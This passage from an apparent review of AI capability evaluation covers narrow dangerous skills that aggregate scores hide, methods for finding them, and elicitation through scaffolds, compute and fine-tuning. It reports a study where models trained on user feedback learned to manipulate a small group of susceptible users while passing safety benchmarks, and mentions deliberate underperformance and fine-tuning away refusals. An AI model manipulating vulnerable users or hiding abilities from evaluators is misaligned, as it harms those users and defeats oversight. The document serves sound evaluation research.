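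General benchmarks don't normally include identifying strangers, so an overall score couldn't have measured this ability. Still, the agent probably isn't much better at this than at related tasks. It needed no special training, and the task draws on reading, web research and weighing evidence, which developers try to improve for ordinary customers. A rising overall score would have been a reasonable basis for expecting progress, but it couldn't have shown when identifying strangers would become cheap and reliable enough to be worthwhile for attackers.

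Of the three cases, the privacy one comes closest to a practical attack, because the model works without a skilled partner and directly produces what the attacker wants. Lermen and colleagues point out that the agent relies on clues a skilled investigator would also notice, so the change is mainly in cost. At $4 a profile, $1,000 pays for 250 attempts, and few people could previously have paid for 250 investigations.

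### Persuasion and model size

Persuasion offers a more direct test of whether a narrow skill follows general ability. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, in which 19 models tried to change people's minds on political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect was the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group.

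Persuasion partly follows general ability. Hackenburg and colleagues compared models by the computing power used in their initial training, which is only a rough stand-in for an aggregate benchmark score, though the two usually rise together. Across all the models, ten times as much computing power was associated with an extra 1.6 points of persuasion. When they gave a set of open models the same further training for conversation, the figure was 1.8 points.

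The relationship was much weaker among models that companies had refined by their own methods. Among these, ten times more computing power was associated with only 0.3 extra points (interval −1.2 to 1.9). Two versions of GPT-4o of similar size show why. The March 2025 version moved opinions by 11.8 points and the August 2024 version by 8.6. In a head-to-head comparison, the gap was 3.5 points, slightly more than the overall trend would give for 100 times more computing power. The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than the considerably larger GPT-4.5.

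Anyone who wants a persuasive model can also optimize for persuasion directly. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a separate reward model to predict which reply would change a person's mind the most. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked one. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9. It was then at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which took roughly 50 times as much computing power to train.

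This is the clearest example in these fields of a model with modest general ability matching a much stronger one at a single task. But the small model relied on a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that Hackenburg and colleagues had trained on more than 56,000 conversations with real people. An attacker would need similar data and a capable model to choose among the small model's replies. The gain was also much smaller, about 0.6 points on average, for models that companies had already refined.

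Giving the models information about the person they were talking to added only about 0.4 points. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts this small effect with an earlier study by Matz and colleagues, in which messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones.

### AI against skilled persuaders

A high persuasion score matters more if the model also outperforms skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading models with several groups of human persuaders in text conversations about political issues. The models beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes.

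The advantage seems to come from the amount of information a model can produce. A typical model message had 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the models write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the models no longer had an advantage over debaters who had since received coaching. Across the groups of humans and models, the number of factual claims in a conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%.

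If volume matters more than accuracy, a model may not need to know much to be persuasive. That would help explain why overall ability only loosely predicts persuasiveness. But the experiment compared models with people, and wasn't designed to test whether persuasiveness rises with a model's overall score.

The skill affected what people did as well as what they said. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Talking with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence relative to a control group, and talking with a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

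Most of the effect on opinions later faded. Among people who answered again after five to ten months, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect fell from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. After about four and a half months, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. A campaign trying to change votes next year would therefore get far less than the first figures suggest, unless it could talk to voters repeatedly. A fraudster may need the victim to stay convinced only until the money is gone, although the experiment tested nothing larger than a £1 donation.

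Reaching people is another obstacle. The participants were paid volunteers, and their conversations about politics lasted a median of 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that such long conversations would be easy to reproduce elsewhere, and they note that the number of people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is.

### Harmful behaviour towards a few users

An average over users can hide differences, just as an average over tasks can. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to earn positive ratings from simulated users. Some conversations resembled therapy. For example, a user might say they were tempted to take drugs and ask for advice.

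Most of the simulated users rated sensible advice highly, but a small group gave high ratings when the model encouraged the harmful habit. Even when this group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to identify its members from background details and encourage the habit in them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

This result concerns learned behaviour as well as ability. Before the extra training, the main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, almost always behaved well in these conversations. It could presumably already write harmful encouragement, so the training mostly changed what it tended to do. The ability involved was identifying susceptible users and adjusting its replies to them. The behaviour arose from training the model to please users, without any attacker involved, but someone who wanted to manipulate people could deliberately reward a model for the same behaviour.

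Williams and colleagues then gave the trained models standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and toxic language. The model that had learned to target 2% of users scored no worse than before its training. The tests included none of the users it targeted, so nether an average score nor a breakdown of the results could have revealed its harmful replies to them. Even if 2% of the users in the tests had been of that kind, harmful replies to them would have changed an average rate by no more than two percentage points.

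When Williams and colleagues tried to fix the problem by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training, they made it harder to detect. The models did better on the benchmarks but remained almost as harmful in the therapy conversations.

The researchers simulated all the users and instructed some of them to act susceptible. Real people would give less consistent signals, which might make them harder to pick out. But the targeting also appeared when the background text no longer described these users as gullible, so it did not depend on an explicit label.

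Another language model could recognise the harmful therapy replies when it read conversations like those used in training. Williams and colleagues point out that only the developer can make that check, because outside testers don't have the training conversations and may never find the details that trigger the behaviour.

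## How can evaluators find strengths that nobody thought to test?

Some narrow abilities, unlike the targeting of susceptible users, may already show in a benchmark's results but go unnoticed because nobody has grouped the relevant items. Evaluators can start with those results, then write new tasks, predict results on tasks they haven't run, and learn from the people who use the model.

### Searching existing results

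Someone has to choose the slices before breaking down a score. A benchmark's own categories are often too broad, and sorting thousands of items by hand takes too long. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, automate the sorting in four stages:

1. A language model reads each item and describes the ability it requires, leaving out the item's specific content.
2. Another model turns each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers.
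3. An algorithm divides the items into clusters with similar numbers, then divides each cluster again, until every item stands alone. At each split it tries several numbers of clusters and keeps the cleanest division.
4. Working upwards from the single items, a language model describes each cluster in words that cover everything inside it.

The result is a tree. The root contains the whole benchmark, and each node below the root contains a narrower group of items. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% at the node for counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% at the node for using trigonometry in geometry.

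Zeng and colleagues designed the method to find weaknesses. Starting at the root, it tests whether the model's accuracy at each node is significantly below a threshold the user sets. It reports a node only if all the reasonably large nodes directly beneath it are also below the threshold, and otherwise looks further down. This keeps it from reporting algebra as a weakness when a model struggles only with abstract algebra.

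To find strengths, an evaluator reverses the test and looks for nodes significantly above a threshold, such as the model's overall score plus 20 points. The search can find a strong branch inside an ordinary one because it continues below nodes that don't pass. The jaggedness index shows only how much unevenness there is, not where it is.

Zeng and colleagues built each tree from some of the items and checked it on the rest. The weaknesses their method found were more genuine than those found by two rival methods, since models scored lower on the unseen items that tested them. The researchers also generated results for a hypothetical model with ten known weaknesses, and their method usually recovered these more accurately than either rival.

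They tested strengths less thoroughly. On four benchmarks, models generally scored above the threshold on unseen items from strong nodes, and raising the threshold generally raised those scores. The pattern also held when they built the tree from MATH and checked it on a separate college mathematics benchmark. But they didn't plant any hidden strengths, so their experiments don't show how many the search would miss.

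A high score at one node doesn't establish a local capability, because some topics are easy for every model. GPT-4o mini may have done well on combinations because those problems were easier. An evaluator should compare the model's score at that node with the scores of other models of similar overall ability.

Zeng and colleagues made this kind of comparison using data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They ranked 64 models at every node and looked for nodes where strong models did unexpectedly badly. At a node about communication in sensitive contexts, two much weaker models, Zephyr-7B-β and Alpaca 13B, ranked well above GPT-4. The node contained many toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. The weaker models ranked higher mostly because they were more willing to comply, so evaluators need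 to read a node's items before drawing conclusions from its score.

### Strengths that are only luck

A large tree gives an evaluator hundreds of chances to be misled. Suppose a model is equally good at everything, and an evaluator tests 200 slices for unusually high scores at the 5% level. An ordinary slice then has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so

expected false discoveries = 200 × 0.05 = 10.

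Anyone who saw only those ten slices would see what looked like remarkable abilities, but none would be real. The slices in a tree overlap, so the false discoveries cluster, but their expected number stays the same. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they don't correct for false discoveries, and leave users to allow for them when choosing the threshold.

A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. If the model's overall score is 40% and each slice has 20 items, the model now needs 17 correct answers on a slice to pass instead of 13. The model in the earlier example, with 18 out of 20, would still pass, since luck would produce that result only about five times in a million. But a model with a true success rate of 70% on a slice will reach 17 correct answers only 11% of the time, compared with 77% for 13. The correction removes false discoveries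 but also hides most real strengths of that size.

Evaluators can do better by applying the lenient test first and then retesting the slices that pass, using new items. Suppose the model's true success rate is 70% on five of the 200 slices and 40% on the other 195. The evaluator picks every slice where the model answers at least 13 of 20 items correctly, writes 50 new items for each, and accepts the slices where it answers at least 30 of the new items correctly.

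| | Ordinary slices | Real strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Number of slices | 195 | 5 |
| Chance of passing the first test | 2.1% | 77% |
| Expected number that pass | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Chance of passing the second test | 0.3% | 95% |
| Expected number that pass both | 0.01 | 3.7 |

(The chance in the first test is 2.1% and not 5% because scores come in whole items, and a pass mark of 12 would let through slightly more than 5% of ordinary slices.)

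About eight slices pass the first test, half of them by luck. The second test removes nearly all the false discoveries and keeps nearly all the real strengths. It requires about 400 new items, whereas retesting every slice the same way would take 10,000.

The evaluator has to use new items because they chose these slices for their high scores on the old ones. If the model got 13 out of 20 on an ordinary slice by luck, rechecking those answers will still give 65%, but the model will probably score about 40% on new items of the same kind.

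New test items are also becoming cheaper. *BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026) uses AI agents to build software-engineering benchmarks from a written specification. Each item takes an average of 36 minutes and costs $0.79, so 400 items would cost about $316. Bouzenia and Pradel caution that an item can run correctly without being a valid test, so somebody still has to check validity.

Even with this check, slicing can't reveal an ability that is missing from the test or hidden by weak elicitation. It can also miss an ability if the labelling model scatters the relevant items over several branches, because no single node will stand out. In the earlier chest X-ray example, a tree organised by diagnosis would have put patients with and without a chest drain in the same branch and hidden the difference between them.

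### Generating new tasks

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, use one language model, the "scientist", to invent tasks for another, the "subject". The scientist receives a random sample from an archive of earlier tasks, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting. It then proposes a new family of tasks and writes code that gives the instructions and marks the answers. GPT-4o marks the answers to questions that have no single correct answer.

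The scientist checks its own work for errors and adjusts the task's difficulty to the subject's performance. It then compares the proposed task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it unless it is different enough to be interesting. The subject attempts each remaining task several times. The archive records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness.

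With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 broad groups, at about $0.10 per task. Human reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They also largely agreed with the automatic marking, with an F1 score of 0.86. (F1 combines the share of automatic passes that reviewers accepted with the share of reviewers' passes that the automatic marking also gave, and perfect agreement gives 1.) They agreed with it less on very difficult tasks, and the automatic marking was slightly too generous.

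Generous marking is a particular problem in a search for strengths because it produces false ones. One success that Lu and colleagues present as surprisingly good spatial reasoning is doubtful for this reason. The task asks for a three-dimensional object that matches three described views, and GPT-4o answered with a square pyramid. But the described views contradict each other. The front view is a square of side 4 topped by a triangle of height 3, for a total height of 7, while the side view has a total height of 5. A pyramid also wouldn't have a square in its front view. GPT-4o's success on a 17-clue variant of Einstein's riddle, a logic puzzle, is more convincing. Lu and colleagues couldn't find that version online, so GPT-4o probably hadn't memorised the answer.

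Lu and colleagues also gave all 1,330 tasks to a weaker model, Llama 3 8B. It did worse than GPT-4o on nearly every group of tasks, though the gap was smaller in creative writing. This fits the strong general factor in benchmark scores, but it isn't a good test for hidden strengths in the weaker model, because the scientist model had tailored the tasks to GPT-4o and the researchers compared averages over whole groups.

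After 5,000 rounds, about a fifth of the scientist's proposals still counted as new. Repeated runs ended with similar collections of tasks, which makes the results more reproducible but also suggests that running the same scientist again would leave many of the same gaps.

Using a different model as the scientist can fill some of these gaps. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented the tasks for GPT-4o, it produced 2,873 in 46 groups. They covered many of the same areas but included more unusual tasks, such as designing a language for a species that communicates by echolocation. Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientists for this reason. Even so, models trained on much of the same text may leave the same gaps.

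The experiments also covered only text tasks with a single reply, so they couldn't have revealed an ability that needs tools or many steps. A model that chooses tasks by its own judgment of what is interesting may never propose the tedious technical work that an attacker needs. Evaluators can narrow the search by changing the starting tasks and the instructions. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) uses similar prompts, including some for generating a task that is more complex than the previous one or explores beyond it.

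Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, search specifically for topics on which the usual ranking of models breaks down. Within a field such as history, GPT-4 proposes five topics and writes 50 questions about each with the help of Wikipedia articles. A model under test answers without seeing the articles. GPT-4 then sees the scores and proposes five more topics that it expects to be harder. After eight rounds, Li and colleagues test all their models on the proposed topics and choose one by difficulty, by how far apart the models' scores are, and by novelty:

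novelty = 1 − rank correlation between predicted and actual scores.

In AutoBencher, a topic is novel if models' results on existing benchmarks poorly predict their results on that topic. The rank correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.95 on existing history tests and 0.61 on AutoBencher's history topics. In mathematics, it fell from 0.76 to 0.16.

Some models with low overall rankings did surprisingly well on particular topics. OpenChat-3.5 ranked eighth on average on existing economics tests but second on Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford, where it nearly matched Claude 3 Sonnet. GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from seventh to third on secret societies. Reviewers found errors in about 5% of the questions, similar to the rate in benchmarks written by people, and each run cost about $15.

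These results don't show how common such reversals are, because Li and colleagues chose the topics with the biggest surprises. A score on 50 questions also has a standard error of up to 7 points, so the most unusual result among 40 topics is likely to be partly due to chance. AutoBencher reduces this problem by writing a larger set of questions on the topics it selects.

The search also favours topics where the tested model does badly, so it finds strengths mostly by accident. An evaluator could instead make the search favour topics where one model scores far above its predicted score. That would be a small change to the formula, but Li and colleagues haven't tried it.

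### Predicting results from a task's demands

No task generator can produce every task an attacker might care about. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) predict a model's result on a new item from what the item demands. They defined 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences, with levels from 0 to 5 or more. GPT-4o then rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on every scale, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people.

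They tested 15 models on these items. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only items whose demands on the other scales are no higher than that level. One small DeepSeek model, for example, has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. It took two benchmarks that their creators describe as tests of mathematical reasoning. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, where a typical item demands levels of 2 and 1 on those scales, and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, where the demands are around 4 and sometimes 5.

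Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical predictor for each model to estimate its chance of solving a given item, using the item's 18 demand levels and how easily someone could guess the answer. They measured the predictor's accuracy with the AUROC, which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen item the model solved a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen item the model failed. Random guessing would score 0.5.

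| Items to predict | AUROC |
|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.81 |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.75 |

The model's average score has an AUROC of 0.5 in every case, because it gives every item the same chance of success. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about the same research, reports about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-4o solved 71% of the items in the collection, so always predicting success would have been 71% accurate.

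This method lets an evaluator rate a task that no model has attempted, whereas item response theory needs other models' results on an item before it can place that item on its scale. Someone with a list of the steps in an attack could rate each step, estimate which ones a model could complete, and build tests for those first.

However, the scales are too broad to identify a narrow strength. Computer science shares a knowledge scale with mathematics, logic and statistics. Tasks involving two different kinds of software flaw could easily receive the same 18 ratings, and the predictor would then give a model the same chance of success on both, even if the model was excellent at one and useless at the other.

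The predictor's mistakes may be more useful. If a model keeps solving items that the predictor rated too hard for it, and those items have something in common, they are good candidates for a local capability. Evaluators would still need to confirm this on fresh items, as with any other slice. Zhou and colleagues suggest using their predictions to guide red teaming, in which testers probe a system for problems, but they don't report a search for hidden strengths.

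Predictions on new benchmarks are also less dependable for the models that worry security evaluators most. In the preprint of the same study (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), moving to new benchmarks lowered the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. According to the preprint, the AUROC likely fell overall because the twenty benchmarks leave many combinations of demands untested and include few items hard enough to challenge the best models.

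Categories borrowed from human psychology may also not suit AI models. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 psychological tasks. Grouping the tasks by the human ability they are supposed to measure did not reliably improve prediction over grouping them at random, though a modest improvement would have been hard to detect with only 13 tasks. Zhou and colleagues, however, found that their scales predicted results better than two other ways of classifying the items, so some human categories seem useful.

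### Experts and real users

People often discover what a model can do by trying things. Lu and colleagues give the example of users who noticed that models couldn't count the letters "r" in "strawberry". Experts can do the same more systematically in their own field, and they know which steps usually hold an attacker up. They can also follow up an apparent failure, as clearbluejar did by rescanning the FreeBSD file. A benchmark would have recorded two failures without any follow-up.

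Experts mostly test what they know. Someone who specialises in operating-system flaws is unlikely to discover that a model can identify anonymous authors. Experts may also not bother to retry a task that an earlier model failed a year ago.

Experts can also credit a model with their own contribution, such as the hints AISLE gave its small models. To check how much the model contributed, an evaluator can record all the hints and repeat the test without them. The assisted result is still relevant, though, because a skilled attacker could supply the same hints.

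Users as a whole try far more things than any team of experts. Zeng and colleagues also built trees from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They mention a similar Anthropic system, Clio, which uses Claude to sort conversations by topic or other characteristics. If an analyst finds many people returning to a model for a task that no benchmark covers, the model may well be good at it, which is a reason to write a test.

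Conversations show what people asked for, but often not whether the answer worked. Someone who asks for an exploit and never returns may have succeeded or given up. A task's popularity is also a poor guide to how well models do it, since people keep using models for things the models do badly.

A random sample of conversations can easily miss rare uses. If one conversation in a million concerns a particular kind of attack, a sample of 100,000 has about a 10% chance of containing at least one. Analysts can search for specific words or topics instead, but only if they know what to look for.

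Usage data also become available only after people have access to the model, which may be too late to prevent harm. Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers won't appear in the data. On a commercial service, attackers can divide the work into harmless-looking requests, as Jones and colleagues did when they combined models. An analyst who sorts conversations by topic would probably classify those requests as ordinary programming.

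## How much can prompting, tools and training raise performance on one task?

A low score may understate what a model can do, even if the test contains exactly the task an attacker needs. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran several models on Cybench, a benchmark of 39 "capture the flag" challenges, which are security puzzles whose solution is a hidden string of text. Claude Fable 5 scored 0% because it refused in all 117 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol refused in 106 runs and solved the puzzle in the other eleven, for a score of 9.4%. The puzzles in those eleven runs may have been easy. Still, neither score is a good measure of what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals.

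Security evaluators try to estimate how well an attacker could get a model to perform. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines human-bounding elicitation as a procedure that puts an upper bound on the dangerous performance a human adversary could achieve by modifying a model or interacting with it. Even a careful test can give too low a score if the model deliberately underperforms.

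### Failures that are easy to fix

In March 2024, METR published guidelines that classify a model's failures by how easily an evaluator could fix them. Spurious failures have little to do with ability, and each has a simple fix that works on nearly every task. They include a bug that cuts off the instructions, a refusal, and an agent submitting its answer unchecked with plenty of its budget left. Real failures, such as reasoning wrongly about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. Some failures fall in between, as when an agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget. An evaluator could tell it to hurry, but that might lower its performance on other tasks.

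Under METR's guidelines, the evaluator first improves the setup on practice tasks and then runs the real test. If a spurious failure occurs in the real test, the evaluator may fix it or count the run as a success, but may do neither for a real failure. METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way.

Evaluators now do some of this routinely. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), a researcher read the transcripts of surprising failures and found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks. The researcher re-scored those runs and checked all the runs for cheating. Evaluators have also begun to allow much more computation. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, AISI now tests leading models at several compute budgets, including very large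 ones for the hardest tasks.

### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

Changing the prompt is the easiest way to improve performance. Some of the spurious failures on METR's list occur because the model lacks information about the date or how its tools work, and a few extra lines of text can fix them. An evaluator can also include worked examples of good answers.

The choice of scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and sequence of steps, can greatly affect performance. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a result from Pimpale and colleagues (2025) that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on a set of software repairs with little elicitation and 62.2% with much more. Starace tested five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general research tasks that require browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. The simplest scaffold had the model act, look at the result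 and act again, while the other two made it write a plan first. On the harder questions, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds, compared with 6 points for GPT-5.5. Opus also gained more from the planning scaffolds on these questions than the two smaller Claude models did, contrary to Starace's prediction that the most capable models would depend least on their scaffolds.

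Planning alone probably adds less than 28 points. The simple scaffold also had different web tools, and Starace switched off the models' built-in reasoning, which might have served some of the same purpose as a written plan. The 28-point difference also excludes runs affected by a software fault. If those runs count as failures, the difference is 14 points.

METR found no clear difference between reasonably good scaffolds. It compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models. When METR resampled its results to allow for chance, Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 a longer time horizon than METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex gave GPT-5 a longer one in 14.5%. An evaluator probably gains most by replacing a poor scaffold with a decent one, and much less by refining it after that.

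### More computation

Testers usually limit computation by the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and this limit can hide some of a model's ability. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security firm Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks at 50 million tokens per attempt but not at 10 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount, so each further gain takes more tokens than the last. The average run at the 50-million limit still cost only about $10.

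A tight token limit mostly affects long tasks. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, and millions for one that takes an hour. The leading models' 80% time horizon on AISI's cybersecurity tasks was roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. No model completed the 32-step network attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI has kept the 2.5-million limit for some of its published time horizons because without it the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The resulting figures are useful for comparing models, but they understate what an attacker could get from one.

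*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether larger budgets help in other fields. The table gives the average gain for six models when the budget rose from the level typical of published tests.

| Benchmark | Field | Typical budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
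| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | Software | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two software benchmarks show small gains largely because their typical budgets were already large. On HealthBench, though, the models had about 600 times as many tokens and hardly improved. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems.

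The gain from a larger budget can differ even within cybersecurity. When Kassianik and colleagues raised the spending limit for DeepSeek V4 Flash from $0.80 to $2.10 per attempt, its score on the attack puzzles rose from 76.1% to 86.4%. Its score on a defensive benchmark rose only from 73.0% to 73.9% when they raised the limit from $2.10 to $4.20. In that benchmark, a model investigates past intrusions by searching a company's logs. The two comparisons start from different budgets, but they suggest that extra spending may help attackers more than defenders.

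The budget can also change which model performs best. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark of complete cybersecurity tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 did comparatively badly on small budgets because its tokens cost more, but it could achieve the best results with a large enough budget.

### Further training

Anyone who has a model's weights can also train it on the task. In *FC-SWE* (2026), further training raised a model's first-attempt success rate on 500 software tasks from 27.9% to 41.7%. With eight attempts, the original model reached 58.0% and the trained one 67.9%. Seven extra attempts helped the original model more than the training did, though the two together worked best.

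Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, one of the models that AISLE later tested, OpenAI trained it further to estimate the worst that an attacker could do with it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a technically skilled attacker who could spend over a million dollars on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing requests, and others to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

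The biology version improved substantially on many tests. On one that asks for written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored 0 because it refused to answer, while the biology version beat the expert baseline of about 20%. The biology version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though Wallace and colleagues had trained it specifically for that. On four outside tests, it averaged about the same as o3, OpenAI's stronger closed model.

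The cybersecurity version barely improved. Its gain on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges was within the margin of error. In five simulated networks, no model, including o3, ever succeeded without hints. Wallace and colleagues tried several other methods, and none added more than four percentage points. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the trained models did not reach its "High" threshold, which marks a significant increase in existing risks of severe harm, in either field.

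Wallace and colleagues also estimated how far retries could take an attacker. They adjusted the repeated-attempts formula to allow for attempts that tend to fail together:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where α reflects how far attempts are correlated, and α = 1 gives the earlier formula. If each attempt had a 20% chance of success, an attacker would need seven attempts to have at least a 75% chance overall with α = 1, but more than 350 with α = 0.31. Wallace and colleagues fitted the formula to their results on the professional challenges and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of them. They consider that feasible for a well-resourced attacker searching open-source code in private, but a deterrent on a live system where someone might notice.

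The study may still have understated the model's abilities. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training datasets were fairly small and that the cybersecurity part contained no real zero-day vulnerabilities. Training a model as hard as possible on the chosen tasks also doesn't reveal a strength in a different one. They tested the model on puzzles and simulated networks, so their results couldn't have predicted its expert-level analysis of the OpenBSD flaw eight months later, when AISLE gave it the relevant code and some context.

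### Can training raise one skill alone?

An attacker might train a model on a single dangerous task and sharply raise its performance on that task while its aggregate score barely changed. OpenAI's study partly supports this. Wallace and colleagues reduced refusals to nearly zero while maintaining results on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. But much of that change was in the model's willingness to answer rather than its ability. The small Llama model that matched GPT-4o at persuasion is a better example of a real gain in one skill, although it needed a second model to choose its replies.

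The cybersecurity results suggest the opposite, because most of the failures had little to do with security. The model managed its time badly, mishandled its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. A model that overcame these weaknesses would probably do better on many other tasks too, which would raise its aggregate score.

Another OpenAI result suggests that narrow skills depend on general ability. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of material from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's initial training, but this produced no noticeable weakness in biology. On both general and biology tests, the model performed about as well as o4-mini, whose training data had not been cut in this way.

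A skill is probably most likely to improve without the others when the model lacks only willingness, a useful habit or some specialised knowledge. Evaluators could test this by measuring an aggregate score before and after training a model on one task. Progress from one model to the next is also uneven. AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests, even as the averages rose. Some of those declines may be due to chance.

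### When the evaluator supplies the skill

Strong elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is. A model that knows nothing about a subject can solve any five-option question within five tries if someone tells it when it is right. McFadyen and colleagues excluded the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Even on the remaining questions, repeated attempts raised scores by 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was correct, compared with 9.3 points when they were not.

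Even the 9.3-point figure may be too high, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its answers was correct. A user who doesn't know the solution has to pick one answer. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks. An attacker testing exploits could realistically get feedback on every answer, but this is less realistic for one working in a laboratory.

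An evaluator can also contribute expertise more directly. In *CyberGym-E2E*, some agents that failed a task received a summary of the attempt and targeted feedback before trying again. Giving such feedback requires knowing what went wrong. Wallace and colleagues note that building some of their biology datasets probably took more expertise than a novice would have. Their result is a reasonable estimate of what a skilled team could achieve, but it may greatly overestimate what a novice could do with the same model.

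METR's guidelines treat a failure caused by the model's habits as spurious only if an attentive person without expertise in the field could notice and correct it. This reduces the risk that an expert evaluator will remove an obstacle that would have stopped a less skilled attacker.

### What to report

Evaluators could test the same task under several conditions and state which kind of attacker each one represents.

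| Test condition | Attacker it represents |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt, one attempt, small budget | Casual user |
| Good scaffold, large budget, no feedback | Persistent user who cannot check the results |
| Many attempts, with feedback on success | Someone who can test an attack in private |
| Hints from a specialist | Skilled attacker who is stuck on one step |
| Further training on the task | Well-funded team with the model's weights |

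For each condition, a report should give the number of attempts, the compute limit, the total cost, the hours people spent on elicitation and the information they supplied. *CT0* (2026), which introduces a cybersecurity model, argues that a Cybench score without a stated budget measures the budget as much as the model. If the score was still rising when the test stopped, the evaluator should call the score a lower bound.

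Irregular has proposed reporting the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each run costs $10 and one in 20 succeeds, a success costs $200. AISI and Irregular found that on difficult tasks the cost per success first falls as the token budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. The calculation should also include the evaluators' time, since an expert's help may cost far more than the tokens.

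The effect of hints is harder to measure, but the defensive benchmark that Kassianik and colleagues used handles this by revealing a hint after each wrong answer and deducting points for it. GPT-5.6 Luna eventually answered 93.5% of the questions correctly but earned only 83.7% of the points. Part of the gap is due to some questions being worth more than others, but the two figures together give some idea of how much help the model needed.

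Under METR's guidelines, evaluators should also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to make such an improvement.

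## Can a limited set of tests rule out a dangerous ability?

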